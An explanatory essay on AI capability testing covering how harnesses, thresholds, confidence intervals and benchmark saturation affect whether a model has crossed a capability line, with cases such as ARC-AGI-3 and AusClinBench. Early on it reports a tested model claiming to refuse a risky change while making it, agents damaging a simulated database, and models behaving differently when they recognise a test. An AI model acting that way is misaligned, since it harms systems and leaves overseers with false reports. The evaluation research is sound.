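Starting again with a fresh model works only if one model can substitute for another. Khurdi was studying AI agents in general, so a different model could be used. But if the claim is that a particular model has crossed a threshold, testers have to use that model. They can get similar protection by holding back a second set of tasks and running the repaired harness on those.

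During development, one of the models Khurdi tested often said it was refusing the risky change while making it anyway. Khurdi hoped to show that agents in general do this, but the two large held-out models caused damage in 16 runs of the same job and claimed to have refused in only one of them. Under the frozen, registered criteria, Khurdi had to drop the general claim.

Khurdi did not follow every frozen rule, though. Under the registration, a result was invalid and had to be rerun if more than 20% of its runs ended in errors. Two results from the held-out models exceeded this limit, with errors in 9 of 16 and 6 of 16 runs. Khurdi kept both, disclosed the breach and also recalculated the main figure without them.

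That figure was the chance that a single test run would miss a problem. For each pairing of a model and a job in which damage ever occurred, Khurdi calculated the share of runs without damage. The registered threshold was a "pooled" miss rate above 50%, which could mean either a simple or a weighted average. Damage occurred in five held-out pairs, with miss rates of 25%, 37.5%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5%. Their simple average is 57.5%, above the threshold, but their average weighted by number of damaging runs is 49.4%, below it.

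Khurdi treated the plain average as the main reading and reported both readings. The study also had fewer pairs than the registered minimum of eight, so Khurdi did not count the result as confirmed under either reading. Khurdi could have reached eight by adding weaker models, which cause damage in more jobs, but declined because this would have defeated the purpose of the minimum. Testers can catch ambiguous wording like this by writing the decision rule as a short program and running it on invented results before freezing the rule.

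### One model, two verdicts

The harness is the hardest item on the checklist to freeze. If it stays the same for years, testers can compare one generation of models with the next. But developers build new models to work with new software, so an old harness may understate what they can do. If testers adapt the harness to each model, they see more of what that model can do, but the test then differs slightly from model to model.

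This conflict became acute in 2026 over ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with human players. When the test launched that March, ARC Prize ran every developer's models in the same deliberately plain harness.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that this harness had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much worse than it was. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's earlier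 work when it gets too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to have a standard harness, but a shared harness may still favour some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it probably hurts them more than it would a model trained differently. OpenAI's own products also don't wipe the reasoning after each step. But if every developer brings its own memory system, a higher score may show only that one company's memory system is better.

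By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish results from both standard and adapted harnesses. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the semi-private games with each, the second adapted to OpenAI's memory features. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, adapted harness | Cost, standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, adapted (nearest $1,000) |
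|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100%. It did so with the adapted harness. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

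Suppose someone had set a line at 85%, the target ARC Prize (2025) used in its competition on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 15 points above that line with the adapted harness and almost 15 points below it with the standard one. Both results are correct, and a margin of error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. As with CyberGym, a claim to have reached the line means little unless it names the harness.

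The date of the claim can determine which harness applies. In March 2026 ARC Prize published official scores only on the standard harness, so anyone who froze a threshold of 85% then should judge GPT-6.2 Astra by its score of 70.3%, which is below the threshold. The adapted harness became an official condition only after OpenAI had shown that it raised scores. Adding it was reasonable, and ARC Prize labelled it clearly, but it is effectively a second test with its own threshold and start date.

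Reasoning effort doesn't affect whether GPT-6 Astra passes an 85% threshold. The model passes at every setting with the adapted harness and at none with the standard one. With a 50% threshold, though, effort would decide the result on the standard harness, because the three highest settings pass and the other three don't. Spending more didn't ensure a higher score either, since the cheapest of the six runs on the standard harness scored best. The model scored twice as high with reasoning turned off as it did at the low setting. Part of that difference may be chance, because ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average.

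Mixing the two harnesses also exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any mental task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the standard harness. The rise from 7.8% to 99.9% is 92.1 points, but 37.2 of those come from running the same model in a different harness. The rise on the standard harness alone is 54.9 points, which is still very large.

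Even the standard harness has changed. ARC Prize announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* that it had reworded the default prompt to invite models to carry information forward from one move to the next. In this harness, a model remembers only what it carries forward, so the new wording could easily affect scores. Results from before and after the change are comparable only if someone reruns an older model with the new prompt.

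Readers also can't convert one kind of score into the other by adding a fixed amount. The adapted set-up raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points on the public games and GPT-6 Astra's by 37 points on the semi-private ones. It raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by about 30 points, which was the most it could gain before reaching the maximum.

### Standard and best-effort conditions

The usual solution is to report results under two conditions side by side, as ARC Prize now does. In the standard condition, every model gets the same harness, tools and budget. In the best-effort condition, testers use the best set-up they can find for each model within stated limits, which brings the score closer to what a skilled user could achieve.

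OpenAI's guide for outside testers recommends matching the test set-up to the claim. To say that one model is better than another, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses. To say what a model can do, they should use the strongest credible set-up. To say that a company's safeguards hold, they should attack them as hard as a realistic opponent would, including by building special software for the attack. The guide states that "avoidable under-elicitation", which means needlessly holding a model back in a test, "is a measurement failure".

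OpenAI has a commercial interest in this advice, because generous set-ups make its models look better. It also asks outside testers to run its models at least once in Codex, its own coding software. But the same advice works against the company when a high score would trigger safeguards. A developer that advertises a score from an adapted harness has no good reason to use a weaker harness when testing the same model for dangerous abilities.

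A best-effort score still depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. OpenAI notes that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% in simulated cyberattacks run by Britain's AI Security Institute. A single score from such a test is weak evidence of the model's limits, so testers should plot the score against the token budget and mark the threshold on the same graph.

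Suppose the threshold is 60%, and a model scores 45% with 10 million tokens, 55% with 30 million and 65% with 100 million. The model fails if the test allows 30 million tokens and passes if it allows 100 million. A graph of score against tokens shows that the model reaches the threshold at roughly 55 million. The score is still rising at 30 million tokens, so a failure there would be poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

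Testers also have to choose suitable units for the budget. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 a run. A dollar cap buys more work as prices fall, which favors later models. A token cap isn't affected by prices, but different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Whichever unit they choose, testers have to enforce the cap. All twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than $10,000, and ARC Prize gave no reason for the exception in its announcement. The scores might have been lower if it had stopped the runs at the limit.

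When a model can try again after failing, OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost per success. If one model costs $200 an attempt and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $4,000 on average. If another costs $10,000 an attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs $20,000 on average. The first model scores much lower, but it would be cheaper for an attacker who can tolerate repeated failures.

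Models may also recognise that they are taking a test and perform differently, whichever condition the testers use.

### Letting the harness improve under fixed rules

"Best effort" could be used to justify adjusting the harness until the model passes, or stopping while it still fails. METR, formerly ARC Evals, addressed this in its 2024 example guidelines, which let testers improve the harness but fix the procedure for doing so. Testers work on a development set of tasks, where they may change prompts, add tools and train the model further. They continue until they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five most important kinds if new ones keep appearing. Then they score the model on a separate test set.

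Testers may still make some repairs on the test set. If the model failed because of a bug, a refusal or a formatting slip, they may fix the problem and rerun the task, or count it as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, the task still counts as a failure. Some cases fall in between, such as a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Testers may patch over these only if they had decided to do so while working on the development set.

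METR designed its guidelines to avoid underestimating dangerous models. It asks testers to use the best-performing version of the harness, and it treats a significant drop in score after removing or rerunning some of the runs as evidence of gaming. These rules are sensible for a test meant to rule out a danger, but they would be poor ones for a developer who wants to announce a breakthrough, because every judgement call would raise the score. METR described the guidelines as "informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

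Under METR's guidelines, testers should repair a broken harness and run the model again, but under Khurdi's protocol the same repair disqualifies the model. They differ because METR was worried about missing an ability, while Khurdi was worried about finding a pattern that wasn't there. Testers who worry about both errors can list the permitted repairs in advance, log each one they make, and report the score with and without them. If the model meets the threshold in both cases, the repairs don't affect the verdict.

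The rules also have to limit how closely the harness may fit the test. According to the technology website Noqta, François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, allows general settings that any customer can switch on but not harnesses built to solve the benchmark. ARC Prize had seen Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness designed around particular public games. The 97.1% mostly measures what the harness's programmers knew about that game. The two settings that OpenAI switched on for GPT-5.6 Sol were available to all its customers and contained nothing about the puzzles, so Chollet's rule allows them.

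For its ARC-AGI-2 competition, ARC Prize fixed the line at 85%, kept the tasks private and limited the computing each entry could use, but left contestants free to improve almost everything else. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams crossed the line in 2026, and that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. Those results show how far the best available methods have come, but the competition wasn't meant to separate gains from better models from gains due to better software around them, and its results can't do so.

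A model can cross the line in the best-effort condition but not with the standard harness, so testers need to decide in advance which result counts. If crossing the line triggers safeguards, the best-effort result should count, because an attacker won't stick to the standard harness. A model with GPT-6.2 Astra's scores would then have crossed a line of 85%. If the line is meant for comparing generations of models, the standard result should count, and the same model would still be below the line.

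## Deciding whether a score has crossed the line

Even when testers have frozen every part of a test, the score still depends partly on luck. The invented developer's third model solved 78 of 100 tasks against a line of 75%. Those tasks are a sample of a much larger set of similar work, and a different 100 could have produced a different score. A model that can do only 72% of such work would still solve 78 or more in about one test out of nine, and a model exactly at the line would score at or above it about half the time. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same problem in factories that approve a production process on its measured score. A score above the line therefore doesn't count as a crossing until testers have allowed for chance.

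### The interval and its three outcomes

The usual allowance is a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the model's true success rate. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh tasks and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook method takes the score and adds and subtracts a margin that depends on the number of questions. It works poorly on small tests. If a model answers 20 questions out of 20 correctly, the margin is zero, as though nobody could doubt that the model is perfect. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, textbook 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a rate of just 25% for AI agents with three attempts at a task.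 Both groups recommend the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) chose it too for questions marked right or wrong. Its formula is:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is the centre plus or minus the half-width. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 100%, so a perfect score on 20 questions does not show that a model is above 90%. Showing that would take at least 35 questions, all answered correctly.

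The model has crossed the line if the whole interval is above it, and has not if the whole interval is below it. If the line falls inside the interval, the test is inconclusive, which is different from a fail.

Suppose the line is 90% and a model answers 132 of 142 questions correctly, or 93.0%. The Wilson interval is about 87.5% to 96.1%, so the result is undecided. If the model scores 93% on 500 questions, the interval is about 90.4% to 94.9%, and the model has crossed the line. On the 142-question test, it would have needed 135 correct answers, or 95.1%, to cross the 90% line.

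### AusClinBench

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a medical benchmark published in October, shows how such a rule works with real results. It tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which vaccines it funds for whom. Each answer had to match a key exactly. Epstein, a general practitioner, published 30 questions and held out the other 112, but did not publish a hash of the held-out set, so readers cannot check that it stayed the same.

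Epstein wrote the plan on 10 July 2026, before running any model. The plan was to test whether the leading model failed or cleared a line of 90%, using the three outcomes above, and to add questions if the result was undecided. On 7 September, with results from 25 models in hand, Epstein raised the line to 95% on the clinical grounds that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. That is a sensible argument for the 95% line, but Epstein made it after seeing the scores. Epstein discloses the change and a possible motive for it, since the project was to continue if models failed, and a higher line made failure more likely.

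In July, the leading model's whole interval was below 90%, so models failed. In September, GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7% (Epstein scored the other five separately because the guidelines give no firm answer to them). Its interval of 87.1% to 96.0% includes both 90% and 95%, so the verdict is now undecided at both thresholds.

Moving the line has therefore not changed the verdict so far, but it could if the test grows. Epstein estimates that if the model kept scoring 92.7%, about 350 questions would put its whole interval below 95%. By the same formula, about 475 would also put the whole interval above 90%. At that point, the same score would fail against the September line and pass against the July one.

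The higher line also made the verdict more sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. Epstein had taken one answer, on how long to treat a teenager after rheumatic fever, from a 2017 article that a 2020 guideline had superseded. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong. Correcting the key raised the leader from 126 right answers to 127. If two of those 127 were marked right because of other mistakes in the key, the leader would fail the 95% line. It would take eleven to fail the 90% line. One person wrote all the keys, and nobody else has reviewed them yet.

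Epstein also points out that the leader's score is the highest of 28 noisy scores, so it is more likely than the others to have been raised by luck. If 28 models all had a true rate of 90% and made their mistakes independently, the best of them would typically score nearly 95% on 137 questions. The real models differ widely, which makes the effect smaller, but a rule about "the leading model" should still allow for it, for example by retesting the leader on new questions.

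### Why intervals come out too narrow

The Wilson formula treats every question as a separate piece of evidence. Many tests contain groups of related questions, and a model that gets one right will probably get the others right too.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how much more a model's score varies when school mathematics problems are generated from fewer templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the score's standard deviation was 2.65 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.24 points with ten. Intervals that ignored the templates were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

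Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ measures how alike a model's results are within a source. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates. With ten problems from each template, the design effect is about 7.7, so the 100 problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Results on programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a ρ of about 0.04.

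Even modest similarity between questions can change a verdict. If the 500 questions in the example above came in groups of five with a ρ of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8, and they would give about as much information as 278 independent questions. The lower end of the interval would drop from 90.4% to about 89.4%, and the model would no longer have crossed the 90% line. Testers can estimate ρ from earlier results and widen the interval in advance. In Qiu's tests, this brought the intervals' success rate back to between 93% and 98%.

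Counting repeated attempts as new tasks causes a similar error. Suppose the developer gives the third model ten tries at each of its 100 tasks, and it succeeds in 780 of the 1,000 attempts. Treating the attempts as 1,000 separate tasks gives an interval of 75.3% to 80.5%, just above the 75% line. But the developer tested only 100 tasks, which may happen to be easy.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate these two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N attempts at each, they give:

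variance of the score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / N) / M

Adding tasks reduces both parts of the standard error, while adding attempts per task reduces only the part that comes from the model's inconsistency on a given task. If the model's chance of success varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of its 78% score is about 4.1 points with one attempt per task and 3.6 with ten, and more attempts can't bring it below 3.5. With ten attempts, the proper interval is roughly 71% to 85%, so the result is undecided again.

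D'Oro and colleagues used simulations to check the uncertainty intervals around test scores for agents that operate phone apps. When they allowed only for variation between repeated attempts, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time. When they also allowed for differences between tasks and app settings, the intervals contained it 95% of the time.

Whether a score's uncertainty interval should account for the choice of tasks depends on the claim. *New Report*, released in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Repeated attempts can settle a claim that a model solves 75% of only these 100 tasks. A claim that the model can do the work of a software team is about tasks outside the test, so it needs the wider interval that accounts for task choice.

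### Solved once or solved every time

Repeated attempts also let testers choose what counts as a success. Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. A model that succeeds in 70% of its attempts at a task has a 97.3% chance of solving it at least once in three tries and a 34.3% chance of solving it all three times.

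*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave models 20 tries at each of 507 simulated business tasks. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of solving tasks every time, at 47.53%. Kimi K3 would therefore be far above a 50% threshold if one success were enough but far below it if every attempt had to succeed, and no model tested would cross it by the stricter measure. On the coding benchmark *SWE Atlas* (2026), the two measures differed by a factor of two to three with only three tries.

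The claim determines which measure to use. A model that can solve a task even once is dangerous if an attacker can retry until something works, whereas a company that wants to hand a job over to a model needs it to succeed nearly every time.

A high pass@k can also reflect something other than ability. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a leading model's successful clicks and keystrokes on a test of computer use, then had a small script replay them without reading the screen. The script scored 71.1%, slightly above the model's 70.6%. Replaying worked because the test always began from the same screen. They prove that in such a test the script's expected score equals the pass@k of the model it copies. On their own benchmark, which changes the data and layout each time, the script scored 6.9%.

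### Testing release after release

A 95% interval can miss the true rate on either side, so a model exactly at the line has about a 2.5% chance of an interval wholly above it. If ten successive releases are all exactly at the line and are tested independently, the chance of at least one false crossing is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Reporting the first crossing without the earlier tests makes it look more certain than it is.

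Using the same questions for every release makes the tests less independent. This lowers the chance that at least one of the ten models falsely crosses the line, but it makes errors more likely to occur together, because an unusually easy set of questions raises all ten models' scores.

Repeatedly checking one unfinished test has a similar effect. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems, checked an ordinary 95% interval after each batch of results, and stopped as soon as the interval showed a lead. This produced a false lead 16.38% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned check. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) found a false effect 37.6% of the time in a simulated school trial with 100 checks. AusClinBench is exposed to the same problem because its rule requires more questions whenever the result is undecided and sets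 no maximum.

Stricter rules can reduce these errors, but they miss more real crossings. Suppose the line is 90%, each release gets 500 independent questions, and one release has a true rate of 93%. Under the ordinary rule, the tester detects that crossing about 60% of the time. If the tester plans for ten releases and divides the 2.5% error rate equally among them, each release is allowed only a 0.25% chance of a false crossing. This keeps the total risk at or below 2.5%, but the chance of detecting the real crossing falls to about 27%. The tester would need nearly twice as many questions to bring it back to 60%.

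Nobody knows how many models a developer will release, so dividing the permitted error equally may not be possible. *ProxyGuard* (2026) gives a schedule for an endless series in which the permitted error shrinks with the square of the release number. If the total is 2.5%, the first release gets about 1.5%, the second 0.4% and the tenth 0.015%. The total never exceeds 2.5% as long as each release gets fresh questions. But the tenth release in the example would have less than a 5% chance of being recognised. Later releases are usually the most likely to have crossed, so a schedule that saves more of the permitted error for them would suit AI better.

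A simpler remedy is to require a second test with 500 fresh questions whenever a model appears to cross the line. A model at the line would pass both tests about 0.06% of the time, which adds up to about 0.6% over ten releases. The model with a true rate of 93% would pass both about 37% of the time, which is better than under the equal division. The tester needs the extra questions only after an apparent crossing.

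Medicine has had methods for handling repeated checks within one test since the 1970s. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes designs that spread the permitted error over a planned series of checks, with a stricter standard at each. Newer methods allow any number of checks, and in the simulated school trial they kept false effects to around 2%. They too require stronger evidence for a verdict.

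### Who bears the burden of proof

The three outcomes leave open what to do when a test is undecided. Someone announcing a breakthrough should have to show that the model has crossed the line. For a dangerous ability, there is a good case for requiring safeguards unless the developer shows that the model is below the line. The table applies both rules to the 100-task test with its line at 75%.

| Tasks solved | 95% interval | May the developer announce the ability? | Must it add safeguards? |
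|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 53.2% to 71.8% | No | No |
| 78 | 68.9% to 85.0% | No | Yes |
| 84 | 75.6% to 89.9% | Yes | Yes |

The argument for treating the two differently depends on how harmful each mistake is. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026), another paper on manufacturing, sets the permitted risk of a wrong approval at 1 / (1 + λ), where λ is the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a needless rejection. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the permitted risk is 50%, which amounts to going by the score alone. If wrongly clearing a dangerous model is 39 times as harmful as adding safeguards to a harmless one, the permitted risk is 2.5%.

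The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants to do. If safeguards apply only after a test proves that a model has crossed the line, a developer that wants to avoid them benefits from a small test, because small tests are nearly always inconclusive. The developer has a reason to test more if safeguards apply until it rules the ability out. For a model with a true rate of 70%, a test has a 22% chance of ruling the ability out with 100 tasks and a 95% chance with 1,000.

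For rare dangers, though, it may be impractical to ask enough questions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test that finds no harmful output should change someone's mind about whether a model produces it at a given rate or at half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts without a harmful answer shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, a tenfold shift takes about 4,600 such prompts, and 520 would only reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 43%.

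Agents that take real actions pose the same problem. In Khurdi's simulated IT database, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of one task. At that rate, an auditor would need about 18 clean runs before the chance of getting them by luck fell below 5%.

Kaur compares this with medicine, where regulators once took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other disasters, they began to require trials large enough to support the claim. Kaur also shows that a more discriminating test can provide stronger evidence than a larger one. If a test elicits harm from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, one clean result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate.

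If developers had to rule out a danger to avoid safeguards, and none could, safeguards would apply to every model and the test would no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Anthropic still accepted that drawback for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI has also applied safeguards when it could not rule out a danger.

### How gaps in testing delay detection

A crossing can also go unnoticed because the tests don't cover the abilities just past the line. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a simple mathematical model of the resulting delay in detection. Danger is measured from 0 to 10, with the line at 5, and AI systems advance one unit per step. A system fails any test above its true level, and tests at or below that level detect it with some probability. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected.

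If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k, the chance that they have missed the crossing when a system is d units past the line is e^(−kd). The paper's figures fit rates of 2 for thorough testing and 0.5 for weak testing. The expected delay in detecting the crossing is 0.5 steps under thorough testing and 1.5 steps under weak testing. Under weak testing, the chance of still having missed the crossing by the top of the scale is e^(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%.

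Bova and colleagues then reduce testing above level 6, as might happen if there were no money to build harder tests. The detection rate drops to 0.1 from there on, which raises the chance that weak testing misses the crossing altogether to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. For thorough testing, the chance is only about 9%, because most detections happen between levels 5 and 6, before testing is reduced. The expected delay under weak testing falls to 1.27 steps, but only because it excludes crossings that are never detected, so reporting the average delay alone would make the worse set of tests look better.

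If the gap in test coverage includes the line, developers cannot detect a crossing until systems reach the next level the tests cover. Developers therefore need tests on both sides of the line, including some that no current model can pass. If all the tests were beyond the line, nobody would see systems approaching it.

These gaps are in the levels of danger that the tests cover, not in the testing schedule. The time between tests adds a further delay, which averages three months if a developer tests every six months and a crossing is equally likely at any time. The figures also come from invented detection rates, and Bova and colleagues could not estimate the rates of real tests. Their model assumes that danger lies on a single scale and that tests never raise a false alarm.

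The decision rule can also delay detection. Suppose the line is 75%, each new release has a true rate of 80%, and the developer tests each one on 100 fresh tasks. If the rule requires the whole interval to be above the line, each release has about a 19% chance of meeting it, so establishing the crossing would take about five releases on average. A rule that requires safeguards unless the whole interval is below the line would trigger them at the first release more than 99% of the time.

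## Keeping the line in the same place when tests wear out

A fixed line works for several generations of models only if a given score keeps representing the same ability. That can change even when testers freeze the tasks, the harness and the decision rule. Questions get onto the internet, developers train models for that kind of question, people find mistakes in the answer key, and eventually the best models get nearly everything right.

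### How a score loses its meaning

Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions and answers end up in a model's training text. A model that can do 70% of the invented developer's 100 tasks unaided, and has memorised the answers to 20 of them, would get those 20 right along with 70% of the other 80. It would score 76%, just above the 75% line.

A model with a search engine can find leaked answers during the test. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, looked for this problem in 2025. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, they picked out questions that a model answered correctly only with search, checked each one by hand, and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

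Keeping questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training for the test. If a developer knows that a test consists of fixing bugs in popular Python projects, it can train its model on thousands of similar bugs without seeing the real questions. The model gets better at fixing such bugs, but its score becomes a worse guide to how well it does other programming tasks. Whoever argued that a model scoring 75% on the test could do a software team's work was probably thinking of models that hadn't been trained for it.

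Mistakes in the answer key usually lower scores. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that researchers at FutureHouse checked 321 of HLE's chemistry and biology questions with an AI agent and human experts. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers, and another 20% or so depended on interpretation.

The way HLE's makers selected questions probably increased the share with wrong official answers. They sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models failed it, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. If 5% of 70,000 submissions had wrong official answers and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%, and the reviewers would have to catch them.

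Errors in the answer key also lower the highest score a model can reach without memorising the key. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 90%, and a model must get 94% of the correctly keyed questions right to reach a threshold of 85%. If 30% is wrong, no model can reach 85% by answering correctly, and one that does reach it has probably memorised the key.

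Changing the grader can move scores even when the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, reported in August that scores on its index had risen slightly because it had improved its grading. It also runs GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents created by Surge AI. The two companies use the same tasks but feed the documents to models differently and use different AI judges, so Artificial Analysis warns that their scores are not directly comparable. A tester who saves every answer can measure the effect of a new grader by regrading the old answers, whereas measuring the effect of a new harness requires rerunning the old models.

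### When the best models bunch together

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index because models had saturated it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, February 2026) measured how common this is across 60 text-based benchmarks. The study counts a test as saturated if statistical noise could explain the differences between the leading models and the top scores are close to the highest that seems achievable. If the leaders score alike but still have room to improve, the test has stagnated, and better models may get distinguishable scores on it again.

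They measured this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level. Fourteen of those were at 0.9 or above.

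Older tests were somewhat more likely to be saturated (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those up to two years old), although the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself. When the researchers considered all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. Tests that required written answers were no less likely to be saturated than multiple-choice tests. Questions written by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced tests were also older.

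Hiding the questions made no meaningful difference either, though only eight of the benchmarks were private, too few to settle the matter. Secrecy is meant to keep models from memorising answers, and a private test that does this can still saturate because models have become better at the task.

The finding about size is partly built into the formula. If the best model scores 93% and the fifth 90%, the index is 0.83 for a test of 1,000 questions but 0.56 for a test of 10,000, because the larger test has a smaller standard error. So larger tests would look less saturated even if the models' scores were no more spread out.

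The index also uses the best score so far as its estimate of the maximum, so a test on which the five leading models all score about 30% would count as highly saturated. That test is useless for ranking the five, but it may work very well for checking a line at 75%, since testers would see models approach the line long before they crossed it. A frozen line requires a test that can distinguish models just below it from models just above it, even if the test can't rank today's leaders.

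Saturation also depends on how testers count successes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on families of four related prompts, with simple questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly, which leaves hardly any room to set a line. When a model had to get all four attempts in a family right, the same five averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Testers can keep using a worn-out test by switching to a stricter measure, but they need to set a new line for it.

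### Why ruling out suffers most

If the answers to a saturated test haven't leaked, a model that gets every question right has shown at least the ability the test requires, so testers can still use the threshold to confirm that ability. But to rule out a greater ability, they need to see the model fail at something, and models get almost every question right on a saturated test.

The tasks that METR uses to estimate time horizons wore out in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at over 80% of them and could reliably do all but about a dozen. METR put its 50% time horizon at 12 hours, but the 95% interval extended to 60 hours because so few tasks were too hard for it. If someone had set a line at 40 hours, or a working week, METR's best estimate would have been far below it, but METR couldn't have ruled out that the model had crossed it.

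A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, argued at the time that the industry was running out of benchmarks that could put an upper limit on what models can do. Harder tests are possible but increasingly expensive. Having two skilled people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing them. Models might also saturate the new test before it was finished. The researcher predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities in leading models.

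The alternatives also have problems. It takes months to study how much a model helps people, and the developer may have released a better one by then. Forecasters may not know enough about the models, and outsiders may distrust a company's survey of its own staff. Outside assessors with access to a company's internal evidence could do better, but few have that access.

Testers could also use unsolved problems, which are hard enough. Each batch works only once, because the solutions may end up in the next models' training data, but testers can compare several models by giving them the same batch at once. Setting a line at 75% of such problems is hard, because nobody knows how many of them can feasibly be solved.

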